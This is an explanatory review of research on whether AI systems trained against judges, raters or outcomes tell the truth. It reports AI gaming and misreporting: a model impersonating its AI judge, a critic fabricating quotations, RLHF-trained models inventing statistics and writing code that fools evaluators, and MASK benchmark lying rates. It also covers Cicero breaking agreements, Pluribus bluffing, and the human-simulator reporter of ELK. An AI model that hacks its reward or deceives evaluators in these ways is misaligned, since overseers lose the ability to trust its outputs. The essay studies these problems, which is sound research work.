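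*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The study tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. In three pairs, the judge did better with debate than when it heard only from the model that proposed the answer. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests debate works by pointing a judge to something it can check.

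### Training against an AI judge

A substitute for outcomes must also stay accurate while a model learns to score well on it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised the solution and received the remaining share, so six votes in favour gave the solution a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

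| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. It made a bigger difference later in training. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters most when developers have no correct answers to check against, because they can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

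Critics can exploit a judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Even a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by late in training, because objecting brought more reward. It also made up quotations from the solution when facing a deliberately weakened judge.

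Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears directly on the claim that lies are harder to defend than truths. They rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although in a separate test it learned to classify solutions accurately, so persuading this judge was apparently harder than identifying the correct verdict.

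Maths also suits an AI judge. Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it had some ability to check arguments independently. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjects without an objective answer, it may be much harder for a judge to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk.

In their November 2026 review, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The models preferred the better answer only 36 to 54% of the time on average, and 64 to 84% of the time when they had written criteria to follow. Good criteria help, but whoever writes them has to know what a good answer looks like.

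### Learning from a model's own answers

A model can also train without a separate judge. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times. The most common final answer counted as correct, so solutions that reached it earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0. If 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12, ten give 15 and the rest are scattered, training makes 12 more likely, even if the right answer is 15.

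This can work because a model's scattered errors tend to cancel out, as they do among weak chess players. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled. On the third, harder set, DAPO, its accuracy rose just as quickly at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed, while training with the correct answers kept producing gradual gains. Longer training on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

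After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earned a perfect reward, because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. The reward is the same whether a model has solved the problem or always answers 12. By contrast, a Go network that learned to play the same move in every position would lose its games and earn a low reward.

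Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. This used only 1% of the DAPO problems, but it needs some ground truth.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became stable and worked about as well, but the original model's shared errors stayed in the labels.
- They trained only on the third of the problems that the model found easiest. One way of choosing these was by how often the model agreed with itself, which needs no correct answers. Accuracy kept improving for much longer and reached about the level of training on the full set with correct answers.

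The last result is the most encouraging for questions that nobody can score. But agreement is a good guide on easy maths problems because the model usually gets them right, and it doesn't usually get questions about popular misconceptions right.

Yu and colleagues find similar limits elsewhere in their review. In one experiment, a model's average score on maths tests rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of self-training, and further rounds added little or lowered it. They attribute this to errors accumulating in the model's own labels. They also warn that such training can keep fluent, confident errors and discard less certain but more informative answers. Most of the studies they surveyed concern subjects such as maths and programming, where a program can check the final result. Their proposals for extending self-play to open-ended subjects are mostly plans for future research.

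Models can rate their own answers instead of counting them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents requests and responds to them, and a separate reward model scores the responses. Some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, for example, the system learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was appropriate. Adding a quality score from a copy of the original model kept training stable.

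That score gives up to seven points for qualities such as clarity, helpfulness and whether the user will like the style. None of the criteria covers whether the response is true. The trained model did about as well as one trained on an existing set of instructions, but the test measured which responses GPT-4o preferred, so the result is weak evidence about truthfulness.

### Consistency checks

Contradictions can reveal errors without any outside information. If a model gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong, because they should add up to 100%. The contradiction doesn't show which one. Still, removing it helps a little. If the model lowers both numbers by 10 points, to 60% and 40%, the sum of the two squared errors changes as follows:

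| | 70% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| It doesn't rain | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The consistent forecast scores better whatever the weather. But any pair of probabilities that adds up to 100% is consistent, including 10% and 90%. We can only find out which pair is accurate by observing the weather.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a broader measure, which is how well a second model can predict a model's answer to one question from its answers to others. Models with more predictable answers tended to rank higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the response they prefer. But when researchers trained models to forecast events, training on consistency did not make the forecasts more accurate, although training on outcomes did make them more consistent.

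Consistency checks are most useful when some of a model's information comes from observation. If that information includes tables of planetary positions and a theory that conflicts with them, a check might reveal the conflict. There may be no conflict to find if all the information comes from people who share a mistake.

The same post imagines a chatbot in 1543, trained mostly on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right that the earth circles the sun. The chatbot could sincerely answer no without contradicting its other beliefs. It would give the same answer if asked repeatedly, so a majority vote would confirm the error, and a judge trained on the same texts would probably accept it. To find the mistake, the chatbot would have to treat astronomical observations as better evidence than the Pope's announcements, and check which theory better predicts where the planets will appear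 next.

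## Why does knowing better not ensure telling the truth?

A system that knows the truth may still not tell it, because training can reward statements for reasons other than truth, such as making a sale or pleasing a rater. The imagined chatbot of 1543 was wrong about the sun, but it said what it believed. A better-informed chatbot might work out that Copernicus was right and still give the Pope's answer if that answer got more reward. The argument from precedent therefore needs separate support for its fourth premise, that a system trained on outcomes would report what it learned.

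### Accuracy and effect

During training, AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result is scored for *accuracy*, meaning how closely it matches what happens, so exaggerating doesn't improve the score. The same is true of a weather model's probability of rain, whose score doesn't depend on whether anyone takes an umbrella, and of pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy.

Other outputs, such as poker bets, adverts and offers in a negotiation, get their score from their *effect*, meaning what people or programs do in response. Suppose telling customers that a used car has had only one owner raises an AI sales assistant's chance of making a $1,000 profit from 10% to 15%. If customers can't check, the claim is worth $50 on average whether it is true or false. Even if the assistant has the car's full history, it wouldn't earn any more by using that history to decide what to say.

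Evans and colleagues define a lie in a way that fits this case, as a false statement that a system selects because it benefits the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. They are particularly concerned that one system could tell personalised lies to millions of people.

A single program can produce both forecasts trained for accuracy and actions chosen for their effect. AlphaZero, for example, uses its forecasts of a game's result to choose moves that help it win. The two aims don't conflict in Go, because both players see the whole board and a move can't give a false impression of it. In poker, players hide their cards, so a bet can mislead an opponent about them.

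### Why Pluribus bluffs

Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, learned to bluff by playing against itself. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how it trained without any record of human play. The program began with random actions. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much each alternative would have earned, and made the more profitable actions more likely.

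Bluffing makes money because if a player bets only with the best hand, opponents know to fold. A simplified game shows how much bluffing can be worth. The pot is $100, and the player has one opponent. Half of the player's hands are certain to win and half are certain to lose, and the player can either bet $100 or not bet. If the player bets only with winning hands, the opponent should fold to every bet. The player then wins the $100 pot half the time, or $50 a hand on average.

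Now suppose the player also bets with half of the losing hands, so that a third of all bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, and on average gains

1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = $0,

which is no better than folding. If the opponent always folds, the player collects the $100 pot on three quarters of hands, or $75 on average. If the opponent always calls, the player wins $200 on half of the hands and loses $100 on a quarter, which also averages $75. Bluffing has raised the player's winnings by half.

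Like the player in this example, Pluribus always knows which hand it has. But before it acts, it works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and balances these actions so that opponents can't infer its cards from its bets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the program with Facebook, and a video from the university shows it winning with "a massive bluff" against professionals. Over 10,000 hands with five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet). Brown and Sandholm call this a very high rate against such strong opponents.

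The poker program Pluribus had a training signal as independent of human judgement as AlphaZero's, yet it learned to make misleading bets because those bets won money. Pluribus did nothing wrong, since poker players all agree to rules that allow bluffing.

### Cicero's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and can mislead each other in words. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and nobody has to keep an agreement.

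In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Meta's program Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score in 40 online games, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, who didn't know they were playing against a program. Bakhtin and colleagues say they kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

Cicero's honesty came mostly from its design, not from its reward. One part of the program predicts what the other players will do and plans Cicero's next move. A language model trained on messages from human games then writes a message to fit this plan. Cicero could have negotiated from a false plan, but Bakhtin and colleagues had it use the move it actually planned to make. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with the plan. A filter then removed some of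 the inconsistent ones.

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, went further and said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab", according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He also said that "sometimes it changes its mind", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Park and colleagues disagreed. Their study in the journal *Patterns*, as quoted by PeerJ, found that Cicero "engages in premeditated deception", breaks deals and tells outright falsehoods. But The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* describes the program as almost entirely honest.

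Part of this disagreement is about what a promise means. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. Suppose it is playing France and tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel, which is its plan at that moment. Germany then offers an alliance, and Cicero now plans to attack the Channel. The message to England was accurate when Cicero sent it, but England has still been betrayed. Cicero probably won't warn England either, because another filter removes messages that would make its planned move less valuable.

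"Largely honest" fairly describes most of Cicero's individual messages at the time it sent them, but it describes the agreements poorly. A person who made promises knowing they would drop them for any better offer would not seem very honest. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that Cicero accounts only for how its messages affect the current turn, and that a program that accounted for its long-term relationships might use dialogue more strategically. It might keep more promises to protect its reputation, or save its betrayals for when they would gain the most. The Conversation points out that honesty works surprisingly well in Diplomacy, but not if opponents know that a player will never betray them.

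### Self-play in a negotiation game

Self-play can also make messages more accurate when confusion hurts both sides. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 on a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each player. They exchange messages and then submit separate proposals. If the proposals don't match, neither player gets anything.

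If the players' items are worth X and Y to them, the first player's reward is

X + λY.

When λ = 1, the players share a common reward, like the surveyor and the designer of the imagined bridge. When λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own items, so it can gain by lying. For example, it can pretend to want a hat and then "give it up" in exchange for a book.

In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned from the games with above-average scores. After ten rounds, the share of inconsistent messages had fallen from 24% to 4% when the players shared a reward, and from 27% to 6% when each player was rewarded only for its own items. By contrast, Liao and colleagues say that earlier work on the same game, by Lewis and colleagues in 2017, found that self-play increased lying.

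The new result is encouraging, but much of the fall in inconsistent messages probably came from the model making fewer mistakes rather than lying less. GPT-4 counted a message as inconsistent if it misstated what an item was worth to the player, proposed something impossible or contradicted an agreement. Before training, the model often invented items and reached a valid deal in only 7% of games. After training, it reached a valid deal in more than 90%.

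The model also didn't seem to learn much about bargaining. Its scores against people rose because more games ended in a deal, not because the deals were better. A model that hasn't learned to bargain well is unlikely to have learned when a lie would help. With λ = −1, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it didn't improve against GPT-4. Fully rational players in such a game should ignore what their opponents tell them.

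### Rewards for agreeing with raters

A rater's approval is also an effect, and training for it can make a well-informed system say false things even when no one wants to be deceived. Suppose a system's best answers to some yes-or-no questions are right 95% of the time, while its raters are right 80% of the time. Developers reward the system when its answer agrees with the raters' answer. If the two make errors independently, the system's own answers agree with the raters in

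0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%

of cases. The first product covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions that both get wrong. If the system can predict the raters' mistakes, it does better by giving the answer it expects from them.

| What the system says | Agreement with the raters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best answer | 77% | 95% |
| The answer it expects from the raters | 100% | 80% |

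The policy that earns the most reward makes no use of the system's advantage over the raters, and more knowledge of the subject wouldn't change that. If the system's own answers were right 99% of the time, they would agree with the raters in only about 79% of cases. The system would still earn the most reward by predicting the raters' answers, which are right 80% of the time.

Training rewards a system for saying something it knows is false only if the raters' mistakes are predictable. To earn the most reward, the system should say "yes" whenever it thinks the raters are more likely to say "yes" than "no". If they press the wrong button on a random 20% of questions, the true answer is always the more likely one, so the system should tell the truth. Real raters probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, they get 100 wrong because of a shared misconception and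 another 100 wrong through random slips. The system then earns the most reward by repeating the misconception on the first 100 questions and giving its own answer to the other 900. If it gets 95% of those 900 right, it answers 855 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A system is "robustly capable" in the paper's sense if it always chooses the most rewarding behaviour, even when circumstances change. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such system ends up giving the evaluator's answers instead of its own. Real systems are less capable than this, so they may copy some of the evaluator's mistakes but not others.

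### The vault and the two reporters

Developers could try to avoid the raters' mistakes by training only on questions that people can answer with confidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why a system trained this way might still not answer harder questions honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for plans whose predicted video would look good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and a plan could look good because it tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake.

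Suppose a thief will take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict that the video will still show a diamond, the predictor has to account for the photograph. In that sense, it "knows" something that people watching the video can't see. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a system to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. But training could produce either of two kinds of reporter.

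A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that representation and checks whether its location is on the pedestal. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the planned actions.

| | The diamond is there | The diamond is gone, but the video shows it |
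|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Yes" | "No" |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The training scenes include only cases where people can tell what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Training therefore does not directly favour the translator. If the people who label the scenes make even one mistake, the simulator has a slightly lower loss because it makes the same mistake.

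Christiano and colleagues think training might still produce a translator, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works in the worst case, for any plausible way the predictor might represent the world. A method that fails this demanding standard could still work on most real networks. They also consider adding more cameras but don't want to depend on this, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the cameras.

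### What feedback can't settle

Some proposed solutions try to reward behaviour that distinguishes the two reporters. For example, the simulator gives the same answer whether or not the diamond is behind the photograph, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes this idea and a counterexample, in which a reporter earns the reward by behaving randomly.

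Friedl and colleagues show that good feedback isn't enough to guarantee honesty. Their example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that an engineer has labelled without a mistake. The system could learn to say whether code is correct or what the engineer would think of it, and the two would differ only on new code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method looks only at behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable system over another, it may produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

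The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside a network, or training that happens to favour simpler solutions. Friedl and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network as feedback, but they don't offer a solution of their own.

There is some evidence that a model can represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. But these errors were tied to a specific name, and errors that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

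### More convincing, but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward that imitates human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters.

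The passage questions used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. The programming reward imitated how people check code by running only the two simplest tests for each problem. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

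| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed with training. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates from questions the models got wrong both before and after training, so the difference comes from how convincing the wrong outputs were. People didn't put less effort into checking the trained models' outputs either. They used the full three minutes for answers from both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

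After training, the first model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and made up more believable evidence. In one case, it invented statistics that persuaded an evaluator. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 27% of the full set. The program the model had written before training passed 58% of the full set, but evaluators quickly found a mistake in it.

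When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the models exploiting the difference between being right and looking right, not from reinforcement learning itself. Kenton and colleagues' model did something similar when it learned to impersonate its AI judge.

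But the experiment doesn't show that the models knew the right answers and hid them. A small model that can't solve a programming problem may learn to write convincing code without having a better answer. The time limits also made people easier to mislead, and careful experts might have caught more errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Perhaps the model contained no clear signal that its programs were wrong, or perhaps the probe measured the wrong signal.

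### Measuring lies separately from mistakes

To distinguish a lie from a mistake, researchers need evidence of what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets this evidence by asking about the same fact in two ways. The researchers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement. Then they ask neutral questions, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and repeat them to check that the answers are consistent. If what the model said under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, they count it as a lie, whether or not the neutral answers were true. They don't count evasive replies or omissions as lies.

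The test has about 1,500 such situations. The models are from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't describe current ones:

| Model | Share of situations in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% |

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

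The negative correlation may exaggerate the problem, because Ren and colleagues count a lie only when a model has a consistent belief to contradict, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. A small model that changes its answer every time can't lie by this definition, so it may seem more honest than it would if it knew more. The correlation also doesn't show that computing power causes dishonesty, and Ren and colleagues think honesty depends largely on design choices and later training. The results do show that models became more accurate without becoming more honest.

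Many of the lies were also obedient, because the test often gives a model a role or an employer with an interest in the false answer. When Ren and colleagues removed that pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its replies matched the test's verdict 84% of the time, so it could often identify its own false statements. Instructing two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, to be honest reduced lying by 12 and 9 percentage points, but didn't eliminate it.

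## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

People have acquired some of the knowledge in superhuman game programs, mostly by studying the programs' moves and evaluations, but have had less success getting it in words. AlphaZero can't explain its play, because it was trained to output only moves and forecasts of results. Anything else it has learned about chess is in the numbers its network computes to get from a position to a move.

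### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether this activity contains ideas that chess players already use, such as king safety. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into a list of 16,384 numbers, z. The researchers fitted a linear probe to these numbers:

predicted value = w · z + b

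The probe multiplies each number by a weight from the list w, then sums the results and a constant, b. For yes-or-no concepts, another function turns the total into a probability. To train a probe for "White can capture the queen", a program labels up to 100,000 positions from human games with 1 or 0, and fitting finds weights that reproduce the labels. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe is then tested on predicting the labels of new positions.

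A more powerful predictor could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw position. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the raw position, the network has probably computed something relevant to the concept.

Many concepts passed this test. A probe on the middle layers of the trained network could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an R² above 0.75. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search. Probes for several concepts about pawns failed.

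A successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose its moves. A probe for king safety, for example, might be detecting the number of enemy pieces near the king, which is usually higher when the king is in danger. If a probe fails, the network may still represent the concept in a more complicated way than the probe can detect.

The probe's errors can also be informative. In 12 positions, its estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such exchanges because its search plays them to the end, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for them.

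### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involved something it had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search gave a preferred line of play and several worse ones. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

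v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity along a worse one. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it offers more of something, such as space for its pieces, v may measure that something. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero tries to avoid. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs.

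Most of the candidate concepts were useless, because they applied to a single position or couldn't be taught. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, then compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

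They then compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number of positions from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could, which removed another 27% of the remaining concepts. Passing this test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human player may still have thought of it.

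Four leading grandmasters took part in the human test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions, with no explanation in words, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

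| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the puzzles were independent trials, that would be a rise of about 2.3 standard errors, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who saw unrelated AlphaZero games, though it had one for the student networks. Without that comparison for people, it's hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just got better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

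In one position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". This player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, about valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

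### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more players. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A move's score is

100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move),

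with both probabilities in percentage points. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the move scores 97. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game.

Go players' scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before then, a game's first new move typically scored about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points.

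The players could simply have memorised the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. These tests rule out memorising whole openings, but a player who has memorised a corner sequence can use it on a board that is new everywhere else.

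KataGo's scores might also favour players who copy its style. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) provides some evidence against this. It used a different program, Leela Zero, to score 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Winners' moves scored higher than losers', so the scores do reflect strength against people.

The Korean study also found that professionals' play hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, although they could study its published games. Their play improved after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available. With tools built on such programs, players could see several candidate moves, the likely continuations and the estimated chance of winning after each. They could also try their own ideas and see how the program would respond.

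Korean men doing military service had little access to these programs, so they provide a comparison group. After October 2017, players with access improved by about 0.28 percentage points a move more than those in the army over the first 50 moves of a game. There was no clear difference before then. Military service had no measurable effect on the move quality of players who served before AlphaGo appeared.

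This is good evidence that access to the programs improved people's play. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players needed to see the AI's reasoning and not just its moves, but their data can't separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from that of other changes, such as the unlimited practice and instant feedback on mistakes that the new tools also gave players. The tools displayed numbers and sequences of moves, so players still had to work out the reasons for the moves.

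Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves and also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the AI's suggestions. Younger players and players in countries with more exposure to AI improved more. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that knowledge of the game advanced but play became less diverse.

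Players sometimes copy good moves from a program instead of learning to find them. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match, and lost an average of 1.0 percentage points a move over the first 50 moves, compared with 2.4 in other games. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes an account of a Go school where students often turned to an AI program out of curiosity or laziness when a move was difficult. But online cheating can't explain the improvement in the Korean study, because the improvement began well before the pandemic moved matches online.

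### Labelling what biological models have learned

Models trained on biological data have no equivalent of a winning move for people to copy. Researchers often study them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, with only a few active for any one input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing, such as a type of binding site. Researchers don't have to list concepts in advance, as they do with a probe, but they do have to work out what each feature means.

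*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives that job to a language model, which labels features of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. The researchers then turn each label into a prediction that could prove false. For example, a feature labelled "zinc-binding site" should be active at such sites in other proteins. The usual check is whether a language model can predict from a description when a feature will be active. The paper argues that this confuses how clear a feature is with how well the language model describes it.

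Other projects compare features with existing knowledge or measurements:

- *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, tests whether features predict properties such as the presence of a known motif or the result of an experiment. It calls this an initial step and not a validated tool for discovery.
- *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests features of image models on a standard benchmark and in an ecology case study. Success on the benchmark shows that the method can recover familiar categories, which is easier to check than a discovery.
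- Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied two models of gene activity in single cells. Their features reflected groups of genes that work together and proteins that interact, but contained little about which genes control which. Even with data from several tissues, the test found such information for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off.

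A label that passes a test on the model's activity accurately describes the model, but biologists still need an experiment to find out whether the model is right about a protein nobody has studied.

### A chess network with a language model attached

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tried to get explanations of chess moves in ordinary English. Their system, QUEEN, connects a small language model to the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero's network. It first learned to answer questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces attack a certain square. It was then trained on example explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, followed by seven rounds of training modelled on AlphaZero's.

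In each round, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow three promising moves. Another language model combined these explanations into one of the original position. Stockfish checked the moves, and QUEEN then learned to write the combined explanation directly. QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

| Check | QUEEN | GPT-5.6 Sol |
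|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating after 32 games | 2697 | 2071 |
| Recommended move is not a mistake, ordinary positions | 97.1% | 86.8% |
| Whole predicted line has no mistakes, ordinary positions | 66.6% | 61.5% |
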